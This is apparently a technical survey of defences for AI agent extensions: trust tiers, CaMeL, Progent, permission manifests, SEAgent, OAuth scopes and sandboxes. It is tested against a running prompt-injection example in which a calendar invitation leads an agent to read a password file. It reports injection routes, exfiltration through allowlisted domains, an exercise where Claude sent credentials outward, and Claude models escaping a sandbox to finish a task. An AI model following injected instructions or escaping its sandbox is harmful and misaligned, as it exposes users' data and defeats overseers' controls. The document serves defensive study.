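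Pinning is a good answer for files on the user's own machine, if somebody keeps reviewing them. Without continued review, it also preserves old flaws. Revocation is much less developed. The MCP Registry does not let publishers delete a server, and Microsoft's draft postpones the withdrawal of versions. Metere leaves open how to remove a skill mid-session when its signer loses trust. None of these measures helps with the altered web page. For that, Jiang and colleagues recommend watching how skills behave and demoting those that act strangely, which relies on run-time checks.

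### The release-notes example under both schemes

Both proposals concern skills, so applying them to the calendar server and the built-in tools takes some interpretation. Under the four tiers, the calendar server would start in Tier 1, where the model could see that a calendar tool exists but not use it. After checking the company, the developer might move it to Tier 3 and approve the new event by hand. The developer wrote the release-notes skill, so its provenance is certain and it could start in Tier 3. The shell and file editor came with the harness, so a ranking by publisher would put them in Tier 4.

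That ranking would not stop the attack in the stranger's invitation, because the file editor that opens the password file is in the highest tier. Jiang and colleagues include this kind of attack in their threat model and acknowledge that it bypasses trust checks on skills entirely. The harness would do better to apply the tier of the skill in use to every call the agent makes. With the release-notes skill in Tier 3, the developer would be asked to approve opening the password file, or the sandbox would block it.

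Metere's gate works roughly this way, because it applies the level of the active skill. If the release-notes skill is unverified, the agent needs approval to create the calendar event, because the harness cannot by itself undo a change on another company's server. The agent can write the notes without approval as long as the harness can reverse the change. If the developer signs the skill as declared and lists the project folder, the notes file and the calendar tool, the agent can create the event without approval too.

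Metere's rules are inconsistent about whether the agent can read the password file. Opening a file changes nothing, so the approval rules for irreversible calls do not cover it. If the gate denies everything that is not on the list, the agent cannot read the passwords. If it doesn't, the agent can read them, and the gate applies only when the agent tries to send them to a destination outside the list. In the stricter version, an accurate list of what the release notes require would block the read whether the skill was unverified or tested.

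## The case for granting each extension named, limited capabilities

In the stricter version of Metere's gate, the skill's list protected the password file at every verification level. Capability-based security starts from such a list. The harness gives an extension references to the specific things it needs, each with a stated right, and the extension can use nothing else. The harness therefore needs no general trust level for the extension.

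### A reference that carries its own permission

A file's path identifies it but gives no right to open it. When a program passes a path to the operating system, the system usually checks the file's access-control list, which lists the users who may read or change the file. Any program that a permitted user runs can pass this check, which is how ambient authority arises.

With Hardy's capabilities, the reference itself carries the right, so the system needs no such lookup. File descriptors are a familiar example. When a program opens a file, the operating system returns a number that refers to an entry in a protected table. The entry records which file it is and whether the program may read it, write to it or both. The program can use the number but cannot edit the table, so it cannot turn read access into write access.

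A program can get a capability by creating something new, by inheriting one from the program that started it, or by receiving one from another program. It can then pass on the capability or a read-only version of it. Some programming languages apply the same rule within a single program, an approach called the object-capability model. In E, for example, a reference to an object is itself the capability, and code can call only the objects it has references to.

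Under this arrangement, the Tymshare customer in Hardy's account would have given the compiler a capability for an output file instead of typing a file name. The compiler would have written the debugging output through the customer's capability and the statistics through its own. The customer had no right to write to the billing file and so would have had no capability to pass on for it, which would have protected the file without a special rule about billing records. A narrower access-control list would have protected less, because even if the compiler could write only to the statistics file, a customer could still have named that file and overwritten it.

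Capsicum adds capabilities to FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system. It refines file descriptors so that each carries specific rights, and programs can pass these descriptors to one another. A program can also enter "capability mode", after which it can no longer look up files by path and can use only descriptors it already holds or receives from another program. A program that unpacks archives could open the archive and the output folder, then enter this mode before reading the archive. If a malicious archive took control of the program, the attacker would get access to the archive and the output folder but not to the user's other files.

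An agent cannot follow this pattern exactly, because its model can request a file only by writing its name, as the Tymshare customer did. The harness holds the rights and has to determine which of them the model can use by writing that name. A person or program therefore has to draw up the agent's list of rights before the model reads text from untrusted sources, or find a safe way to change the list afterwards.

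### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is a 2025 design from researchers at Google DeepMind and other institutions. It fixes the possible tool calls before the agent reads any outside text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe the steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program in restricted Python that determines which tools to call and where their results go.
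2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the calls. It stores the results in variables that the planning model never sees.
3. If a step requires understanding some text, such as summarising an email, a quarantined model does it. This model has no access to the tools.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, policies written in Python examine the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allow or deny the call.

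CaMeL calls the tags capabilities, but they restrict where a value can go, whereas a capability in Hardy's sense lets its holder act. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes the tags as labels on individual values that record how control and data flow. The planning model's program is closer to a capability in Hardy's sense, since the agent can make only the calls that the program contains.

In the release-notes example, the program would read the project's history, write the notes, check the calendar and create an event. The stranger's invitation would reach only the quarantined model. It might make that model report the wrong free date, but it could not add a step that opens the password file. If the program already contained two branches, the invitation might influence which one the interpreter took. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering".

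Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on their adaptation of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks in which some tool results contain planted instructions. The adaptation splits each task between a coordinating agent and several specialised ones. Across 949 attack cases per model, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the gain came from two older models. The rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fell from 1.5% to zero for Claude Fable 5, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. They warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, because adaptive attackers in large-scale tests have succeeded against every frontier model tested.

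CaMeL also made the agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of industrial asset management, it lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because CaMeL sets the plan in advance. An ordinary agent that finds a record missing can try another tool, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step. The planning model also has to know the format of each tool's output beforehand, so the researchers had to add the format to every tool description.

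*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a greater loss of utility. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but CaMeL scored only 27.5% on utility. PromptArmor, which uses another model to detect attacks, let through 7.5% and scored 90% on utility. All these figures are multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL's security advantage over PromptArmor may amount to two cases. The gap in utility is much too large to attribute to the small sample.

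Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, so their results measure the effect of separating planning from reading, not the effect of the tags. The tags matter when the plan is right but the data is wrong. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a homeowner who asks an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using an ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and grant access, but an attacker had added text that substituted a different ID, so the agent gave the wrong person access. A policy could refuse any ID from an unverified message, but it would also refuse the daughter's, because tags record where a value came from and both IDs came from the same source.

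The interpreter can also miss some dependencies. If untrusted data determines whether the program takes a branch that would change a variable, the variable can keep its trusted label even though its value now depends on that data. This is an implementation fault that better tracking could fix.

The separation can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by a separate copy of CaMeL. A coordinator got information about job applicants from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent, which was supposed to send it to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction. It didn't reach the planning model of the coordinator or the database agent, but the notification agent received the summary as part of its request and treated all of it as coming from its user, so it planned an extra email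 that sent the data to an outsider.

Every attack that still succeeded on the adapted AgentDojo worked this way. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends the trusted request and data through separate channels, and preserves the tags when data moves between agents. It reduced attack success to zero, but lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average. A harness that lets one agent start another would need a similar separation, or the second agent could treat a stranger's text as the user's request.

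### Progent changes the rules as the task proceeds

An agent often discovers what it needs only after it starts work. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the list of permitted calls change during a task, but controls how it grows. Each rule in a Progent policy names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and can set conditions on the arguments, such as allowing Slack messages only to Alice. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

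A model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything else. As results arrive, the model can propose changes. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion otherwise. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can be true together, makes the comparison. Progent applies narrowings automatically. Expansions need approval, either from a person or from a setting that accepts or refuses them. The set of permitted calls therefore never grows without approval, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

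In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, so the model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack, and the approver has to accept this expansion. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow Slack messages only to that user. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model follows it and proposes a rule that allows the forwarding, the solver classifies the change as an expansion and the approver can refuse.

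With GPT-4o acting as the agent and writing the policies, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, which covers ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues found that task completion stayed close to that of the undefended agent on both benchmarks. With other agent models on AgentDojo, task completion without an attack stayed the same or fell slightly.

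The researchers had Progent accept every expansion to simulate a careless user, so these results mainly show how well the model wrote the rules and do not test the approval step. Keeping the first policy for the whole task reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules the model wrote before it saw any untrusted text. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the person had few to review.

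*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool result could lead the model to relax its own policy. The solver detects such a change but cannot determine whether the task needs it, so the protection depends on the approver.

Which tools Progent covers depends on how a developer installs it. It can run as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, which requires no changes to the agent's code but doesn't cover the harness's built-in tools. To cover those, such as the shell and file editor, a developer has to add Progent to the harness itself.

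### Permission manifests for MCP servers

Progent checks the model's tool calls, but not what the tool's code does when it runs. A weather server could answer a permitted request while copying the user's private keys. Permission manifests directly limit what the server's code can do.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) gives each server a manifest modelled on Android app permissions. The manifest lists the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files, running commands, making network connections or reading environment variables (settings that often contain keys). *AgentBound* calls these entries capabilities, but an entry for reading files does not identify any file. The user chooses the specific folder or address when the server runs. A container, a form of operating-system isolation, then enforces these choices and blocks all other access. If the agent tries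 to add a kind of access that the manifest does not list, the system stops the server.

The researchers used models to write manifests for 296 popular servers. Of these, 83.1% needed outgoing network access, 79.6% needed environment variables and 74.1% needed to read files. At least 37% therefore needed all three, which is enough access to steal a user's secrets. The manifest alone does little to distinguish a safe server from a dangerous one, so the user limits the damage by choosing which folders, variables and addresses the server can use.

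Bühler and colleagues report that 80.9% of the manifests were correct, based on developers' replies. They asked the developers of 96 servers, but 74% did not reply. The published percentages imply that 17 accepted their manifests, four rejected them, and four cases were under discussion. The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated versions were identical in 28 cases. Most of the differences were missing entries, which would stop a server from doing part of its job but wouldn't give it too much access.

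In the security tests, a server written by the researchers stole a private key when it ran without a container. With network access blocked, it could read the key but not send it, and with file access blocked, it could not read the key. The researchers also tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from public collections. The system stopped the attacks from eight of them and some of the attacks from a ninth. For instance, it blocked a maps server that secretly contacted an address the user had not approved. It did not stop a time server whose tool description contained instructions for the model to redirect payments made through another server, because the payment server was still contacting an address that its user had approved.

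Bühler and colleagues had no comparable measure of how many tasks the agents completed, but they found that containers added a few hundred milliseconds to server startup and less than one millisecond to each operation.

### A central policy for every component

Ji and colleagues use mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies to every component regardless of the rights it already has. They begin with a formal definition of privilege escalation. For a user's request q, let T_q be the smallest set of actions that fulfils it, including both tool calls and messages between agents. Let T_a be the actions that agent a takes in some state S_i of the task. The agent has escalated its privileges if

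∃ S_i, a, τ ∈ T_a : τ ∉ T_q

Under this definition, an escalation occurs whenever an agent takes an action that the request did not require. This is broader than the usual meaning, in which a component gains rights that nobody gave it. The developer's account is allowed to open the password file, but opening it while writing release notes would count as an escalation. The definition includes the arguments of each call, so sending a required message to the wrong person would also count.

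No harness can check this definition directly, because T_q is usually unknown in advance. Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, approximates it with labels on each tool that describe what the tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and how trustworthy and private its results are. While the agent handles a request, SEAgent records how information flows between tools and agents. One of its rules denies a write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity if unfiltered external content could have influenced it. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call, whereas Progent would block it.

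On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 39.14% to zero. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank, which has 214 tasks and 52 tools. The table shows the percentage of tool calls and arguments that were correct, and the percentage of legitimate tasks that SEAgent misclassified as attacks.

| Tools needed | Correct without SEAgent | Correct with SEAgent | Legitimate tasks flagged |
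|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.33% | 74.73% | 0% |
| Two | 79.27% | 71.34% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 5.13% |

In another version of the test, in which SEAgent managed the memory of earlier conversation, average correctness was 68.29%, compared with 72.97% for the undefended agent. These losses are small, but they were measured on different tasks from the attack results. It is therefore unclear how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks the rules would have blocked, and many everyday requests involve reading an outsider's message and then acting on it.

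SEAgent also assumes that its tools come from a trusted source and are labeled correctly, so it is better suited to handling agents that have read hostile text than extensions that are themselves hostile. In the experiments, a model assigned the labels and people corrected them.

### How far an OAuth scope acts as a capability

Many MCP servers give access to an account on another service, such as a calendar. A harness can already obtain limited access to such an account through OAuth, the standard many websites use to let people give an application access to their accounts. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification of 28 July 2026, describes the process. The MCP server sends the client a list of the scopes a request needs, such as `files:read`. The user gives permission through an authorization server, which issues an access token for those scopes. The client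 sends the token with each request, and the MCP server checks it.

The token resembles a capability because it identifies a server and grants particular rights there. The client must state which server it wants the token for, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other and not pass them on. These rules make it harder for one server to use authority that the user intended for another.

A scope is usually less specific than a file descriptor. `files:read` grants a kind of access without naming a file, although a server can define narrower scopes. If a server doesn't state which scopes a request needs, the client should ask for all the scopes on the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to cover only basic functions, but whether it does depends on the people who write the list.

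The rights can also accumulate. When a request needs a new scope, the client asks for a token that covers the new scope and those it requested earlier. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts the protocol, explains that long tasks may require more privileges as new information arrives. Keeping the earlier scopes avoids interrupting the task, but an agent may still have write access hours after it last needed to write. Unlike Progent, the specification describes only how to add scopes, not how to give them up as the task narrows.

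Authorization is optional, and it covers servers the client reaches over HTTP. A local server that communicates through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from the environment, which brings back ambient authority. A token also doesn't limit which other files a local server's code can open.

Even a server that checks the token generally cannot determine whose text prompted the call, because the harness would use the same token for the developer's request and for one that came from a stranger's invitation. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) explains that each MCP server has to implement its own authorization logic. Some perform no checks, and many authorize once and then store the result without tying it to a particular caller.

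OAuth can also create confused deputies. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns about servers that connect clients to another service using one client ID for all of them. In some configurations, a cookie recording a user's earlier consent can let a malicious client obtain an authorization code without the user being asked again.

### The release-notes example as a set of grants

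The table applies these published rules to the developer's laptop. The calendar server appears twice because its code and the calendar account need different grants.

| Component | What the task requires | Rules that can grant it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell and file editor | Reading the project's history and writing one notes file | Progent rules for particular commands and paths, if the harness includes Progent | Misleading text in the notes |
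| Calendar server's code | A connection to the calendar service and one stored credential | Manifest entries for network access and environment variables, which the user limits to one address and one variable | Misuse of the calendar through the approved address |
| Calendar account | Reading free dates and creating one event | OAuth scopes defined by the service, plus a Progent rule on the event's date and guests | A wrong date, or access to more events than the task needs |
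| Release-notes skill | Nothing of its own | No separate grant, since the agent follows it using the tools above | Bad instructions that stay within the other grants |

If the calendar server runs on its company's computers, the manifest does not apply and the developer can limit only the account.

With these rules, Progent would block the attempt to open the password file because no rule allows it, but broader rules could allow it. For their AgentDojo test, Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task. If someone classified a harness's file reader as one of these tools, the agent could open the password file.

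SEAgent's main rule against prompt injection covers writing and executing but not reading, so the file editor could still read the passwords after the agent had seen the invitation. If the agent tried to read them through the shell, the rule would probably apply, because a shell executes commands. The rule could also prevent the agent from creating the calendar event, since the agent has just read unfiltered text from strangers. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted to avoid similar false alarms. Labelling the calendar as trusted would let the agent create the event, but it would also treat the stranger's invitation as trusted.

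### Who writes the rules

Writing a manifest of permissions for each extension takes modest effort. Two members of Bühler's team each spent eight hours writing manifests for 24 servers, or about 20 minutes per server. Using a model to generate manifests for all 296 servers cost $99.25, which covered two runs with different sets of permissions. Developers can also publish a manifest with the server, so users don't have to start from scratch.

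Somebody still has to check the generated manifest. One developer objected that a manifest gave the server all environment variables instead of only the ones it used. Another pointed out that a server did not need to read local files. Someone who had not worked on the software could easily have missed both problems.

Rules for individual tasks are harder to write because each request needs new ones. A model can write them, as Progent's does, but it can make mistakes. Most of Progent's failures on Agent Security Bench involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Rules written by people reduced attack success to zero, but Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could identify these tools without already knowing which to trust. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that Progent's guarantees depend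 on complete and correct policies, and that people make errors when writing them.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

CaMeL does poorly on open-ended work, such as fixing failing tests, though its drawbacks appear to be shrinking as models become better at planning. Progent can add permissions during a task, but legitimate needs and hostile instructions both reach it through tool results. A person may therefore have to judge a request for more permissions that an attacker has prompted. The 6% figure may also be too low for longer work, since many AgentDojo tasks have clear goals from the start. Metere's worry about people who approve everything without looking applies here too.

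A broader grant is often more practical. The developer could allow the agent to read and change everything in the project folder but nothing outside it. This works well for a file editor, whose arguments name the files, but less well for a shell, because a command that runs the project's tests also runs whatever code those tests contain. Examining only the command doesn't reveal what that code will do, so the harness also needs to confine the program while it runs.

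### Misusing a right that the agent does hold

Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task requires, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one of several valid products. Bühler and colleagues could not stop a server from passing a harmful command to a database the server was supposed to use. Similarly, the homeowner's agent needed to let somebody in, and an attacker changed who that person was.

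Capabilities at least limit the harm. A stranger's invitation that can only change a release date is much less dangerous than one that can reach every file in the account. Conditions on arguments can reduce the harm further. For instance, a harness could allow payments only to one supplier and below a set amount. But if the supplier's account number appears only in an invoice the agent has yet to read, nobody can put that number in a rule beforehand, and an attacker who alters the invoice can redirect a payment the user asked for.

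## The case for confining every extension in a sandbox

If a sandbox confines a program while it runs, nobody has to predict what the program will try to do. Supporters would therefore sandbox every extension, whoever published it.

### Why the boundary belongs outside the harness

NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* (August 2026), which also presents the company's sandboxing software, OpenShell, argues that the environment an agent runs in should have final authority over what the agent can do. NVIDIA reasons that prompts, model safeguards and the harness's logic only influence what the agent tries to do, while the environment applies a given policy the same way every time and the agent cannot choose whether to comply.

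An internal exercise at Anthropic shows why the model is a poor last line of defence. In the exercise, described in *How we contain Claude across products*, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to send a file of cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on network traffic and file access would have stopped this.

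People may not catch such requests either. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show that users were careless.

NVIDIA argues against relying on the harness because users and plugins can change it. In DeepSeek Harness, for example, plugins can replace core behaviours, and NVIDIA doubts that a layer designed to be modified can limit how it is modified. This argument applies less well to Claude Code's deny rules, which are ordinary code that no prompt can rewrite. But a harness can also have bugs. Outsiders reported three in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest, a hook in a downloaded project started while Claude Code was reading the project's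 settings, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic corrected the order of these steps, but a sandbox around the whole harness would have limited the hook even before the fix.

NVIDIA wants the sandbox boundary in place before the harness starts, with plugins, MCP servers and tools all starting inside it. If the agent launches a second agent, that one gets its own sandbox with limits it cannot exceed. Claude Code's built-in sandbox is looser because a process outside it decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic acknowledges that an injected prompt or a tired user's approval can let a command run outside the sandbox.

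Even a boundary outside the harness can fail. NVIDIA concedes that the policy may be wrong, and Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task.

### Four kinds of boundary

The lightest sandboxes use limits built into the operating system. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The harness starts a command with a list of permitted paths, and the operating system stops the command and any programs it starts from accessing anything else. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates the slowdown as very low. The main weakness is that the confined program shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the computer, so a flaw in the kernel could let the program escape.

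A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but shares the host's kernel. How much it protects depends on the setup. In Anthropic's hardened example, the container can reach the network only through a proxy, runs under an unprivileged account and can read the project's code but not change it. A container with access to the user's whole home folder would protect much less. Adding a layer called gVisor, which handles most of the program's kernel requests in place of the host's kernel, makes escape harder. Pure computation runs at about normal speed under gVisor, but work that opens and closes many files can be 10 to 200 times slower.

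A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not directly expose the host. Firecracker, which runs lightweight virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor, because their security depends on the software that creates the virtual hardware.

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that run inside a separate runtime. Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) describes a runtime that offers WebAssembly programs to agents as MCP tools. Each tool starts with no access to files or the network. In Microsoft's example, a user asks Copilot to summarise a web page, and Copilot must first ask permission for the fetching tool to contact that page's domain. Microsoft compares the isolation to a modern browser's, so it is hard to rank against a virtual machine's.

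WebAssembly gives each tool a separate boundary. If the whole harness runs in one container, a malicious calendar server in that container may be able to read the project's code. The containers that Bühler and colleagues built for individual MCP servers also avoid this problem, and they work with existing servers. Microsoft acknowledges in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* that developers would have to rewrite their existing servers for Wassette.

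### Which sandboxes cover an MCP server

A remote MCP server runs on somebody else's computer, so a local sandbox can only allow or block the connection to it. A local sandbox could confine a local server, but many sandboxes, including those in Claude Code and Codex, cover only the agent's shell.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox also leaves out command hooks, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*. Claude Code's own file tools run outside the sandbox too, but permission rules limit them. To cover all of these, a user can start Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which applies the same operating-system limits to the whole process.

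Running an agent in a virtual machine may not confine the servers it uses. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that gives each agent a virtual machine with its own kernel, but according to Docker's *MCP gateway*, local servers that the agent reaches through the gateway run on the host. VS Code can instead sandbox individual servers. According to Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference*, this works only on macOS and Linux, and the user has to turn it on for each server.

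| Sandbox | Agent's shell commands | Local MCP servers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's built-in sandbox | Covered | Not covered |
| Codex's sandbox | Covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's sandbox runtime | Covered | Covered |
| Container or virtual machine around the whole harness | Covered | Covered if they start inside it |
| Docker's virtual machine for agents | Covered | Not covered if they run through the gateway |
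| VS Code's setting for individual servers | Not covered by this setting | Covered if the user turns it on |
| Wassette | Not covered | Covered after a rewrite |

There are practical reasons to run local servers outside the sandbox. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, originally ran them inside its virtual machine. Anthropic moved them out because they were hard to audit there, updates to the virtual machine broke software they depended on, and some needed to communicate with a database or another program on the host. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which to allow. Without the sandbox, protection against a harmful local server in Cowork depends on the decision to install it.

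### Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files but write only inside the working folder, and it blocks network access by default. After introducing it, Anthropic recorded an 84% fall in permission prompts, since commands inside the boundary could run without asking for approval. That figure measures interruptions, so it doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Developers have to turn the sandbox on unless their organisation requires it.

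Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says this reduces approval fatigue, but gives no figure. Commands can write to the current workspace and temporary folders but have no network access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that some folders inside the workspace remain read-only, including those that hold Codex's settings and the project's version history. Without this protection, a command could change the settings that a later session loads.

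When Codex needs to act outside the sandbox, it asks the user for approval, or a reviewing agent if the user has chosen that option. MCP tools run outside the sandbox, so the same approval system has to handle them. Codex always asks before calling a tool whose author has marked it as destructive, but a careless or hostile author could presumably omit the marking.

OpenAI's own staff use Codex with stricter settings. OpenAI (2026) requires them to keep the sandbox on, and its network policy allows expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for the rest. Even these settings deliberately let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval.

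### Network allowlists

Many agents need some network access, if only to install software. An allowlist names the domains they can contact. In Anthropic's sandbox runtime, all traffic has to pass through a proxy, a program that checks each destination against the list, and any attempt to bypass the proxy fails.

By default, this proxy can read only the site name that a program gives as its destination, because the rest of the traffic is encrypted. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to disguise its real destination. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check more closely, but someone must install and manage the certificates it requires. In Codex, the network switch and the allowlist are separate settings, and OpenAI explains that turning on the switch without the allowlist gives commands unrestricted internet access.

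An allowlist can also work as designed and still let data out. Claude Cowork had to contact Anthropic's service, so its allowlist included that address. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a workspace file could make Claude upload other files through that address to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on the allowlist. Anthropic now describes an allowlist as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows everything a program can do there. The repaired proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token, so an upload to another person's account fails.

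OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a similar problem in Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages. The tool could contact some sites without asking, including Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models. The approval covered the entire site, even pages that an attacker controlled. Someone who got text into a session could make the agent send requests there that secretly carried files or other data the agent could read. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* attributes the flaw to approving the domain without restricting which paths the tool could request.

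Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163. The database rates it 6.0 (medium severity). In *Black Hat 2026*, Underhill (2026) gives a more serious account of the research behind it, reporting that attackers could also run commands and steal credentials. The researchers presented this work in August alongside findings on Gemini CLI and Codex.

Claude Code's shell sandbox would not have stopped this leak, because the web-fetching tool runs inside the harness's own process. A network boundary around the whole process could have blocked the requests, but only if its allowlist did not include Hugging Face. A developer who downloads models from the site would probably have allowed it.

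### Keeping credentials outside

If a password or access token never enters the sandbox, code inside cannot steal it. The usual method is to run a proxy outside the sandbox. The agent sends a request without a credential, and the proxy checks the destination, adds the credential and forwards the request. VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* reports that in most production deployments the agent still carries its tokens, so an attacker who takes over the agent gets them too.

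In Codex's cloud version, a setup phase can use secrets to install software, and OpenAI deletes them from the environment before the agent starts. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's password store and gives its virtual machine a limited token for one session. Anthropic can revoke this token without affecting the user's login.

These arrangements prevent credential theft better than misuse. A misled agent can still ask the proxy to delete a calendar event, and the proxy will add the credential if that request is permitted. But the attacker cannot take the credential and use it after the session ends. Anthropic also points out that even read-only access to a code folder can expose keys developers have saved there, and suggests copying only the source files the agent needs.

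### Text still crosses the boundary

The main limit of a sandbox is that the extension's text still reaches a model that can use other tools, because the sandbox restricts only code. Even a perfectly confined calendar server would have to pass a stranger's invitation to the model.

Anthropic makes the same point about a GitHub connector, which can pass every malware check and still deliver a project's description file containing hostile instructions. Anthropic notes that if those instructions lead the agent to send data through a tool it is allowed to use, the log will show only a successful, authorised call. Claude Code and Cowork can therefore inspect what tools return before the model reads it. This inspection makes attacks harder, but unlike a sandbox, it depends on recognising them.

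Putting the harness inside the sandbox, as NVIDIA proposes, addresses part of the problem. The invitation may still mislead the model, but the shell it then uses cannot open files outside the sandbox. The Frontier Model Forum similarly observes that a prompt injection with limited effect on a tightly confined agent can cause a data leak if the agent has broad file access and stored credentials. As with capabilities, a misled agent can still misuse whatever access its task requires.

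### The release-notes example in a sandbox

Used alone, Claude Code's built-in sandbox only partly protects the developer's laptop, because its default settings let commands read files outside the working folder. After reading the stranger's invitation, the agent could use the shell to open the password file, unless the developer had blocked that path. It could not send the passwords out through the shell, since the network is off, but it could write them into the release notes, which the developer intends to publish.

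The calendar server is outside this sandbox. If its code were malicious, it could read the password file and send it away without involving the model.

A stricter setup would run the harness in a container that includes the project folder but not the rest of the home folder, so the agent's tools could not reach the password file. The calendar server would run in its own container, with no project files and a connection only to the calendar service, and a proxy would add the account's credential to each request. The release-notes skill has no code to confine, so only the limits on the shell and file editor apply to it.

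With this setup, the invitation could not expose the password file, even if the model followed every instruction in it. The agent could still write false release notes or delete a real event. It could also copy unpublished project details into an event the stranger can see, because the task requires both reading the project and writing to the calendar.

### What the configuration costs

On a Mac, the built-in sandboxes need almost no setup, but Linux can take more work. OpenAI says that users on Ubuntu 24.04 may have to install a package and load an extra security profile before Codex's sandbox will work. If the profile is unavailable, they can turn off an operating-system restriction instead, but this weakens a protection for the rest of the computer. Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not support native Windows. GitHub Copilot has separate sandbox settings for its app and its command-line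 program. According to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, changing one does not change the other.

A sandbox around the whole harness is also easy to misconfigure. It must let Claude Code write to its own settings folder. But Anthropic warns that if the writable paths include files from which Claude Code loads hooks or servers, a session can add a hook or server that runs without a sandbox at the next launch. The runtime blocks some of these paths automatically, and the user has to block the others.

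Isolation can make products less reliable and harder to monitor. When Cowork's agent ran entirely inside a virtual machine, Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

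Users who accept these drawbacks may still find it hard to judge how much protection a sandbox gives them. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, complains that sandbox makers rarely document their products thoroughly, and praises Anthropic's account as an exception.

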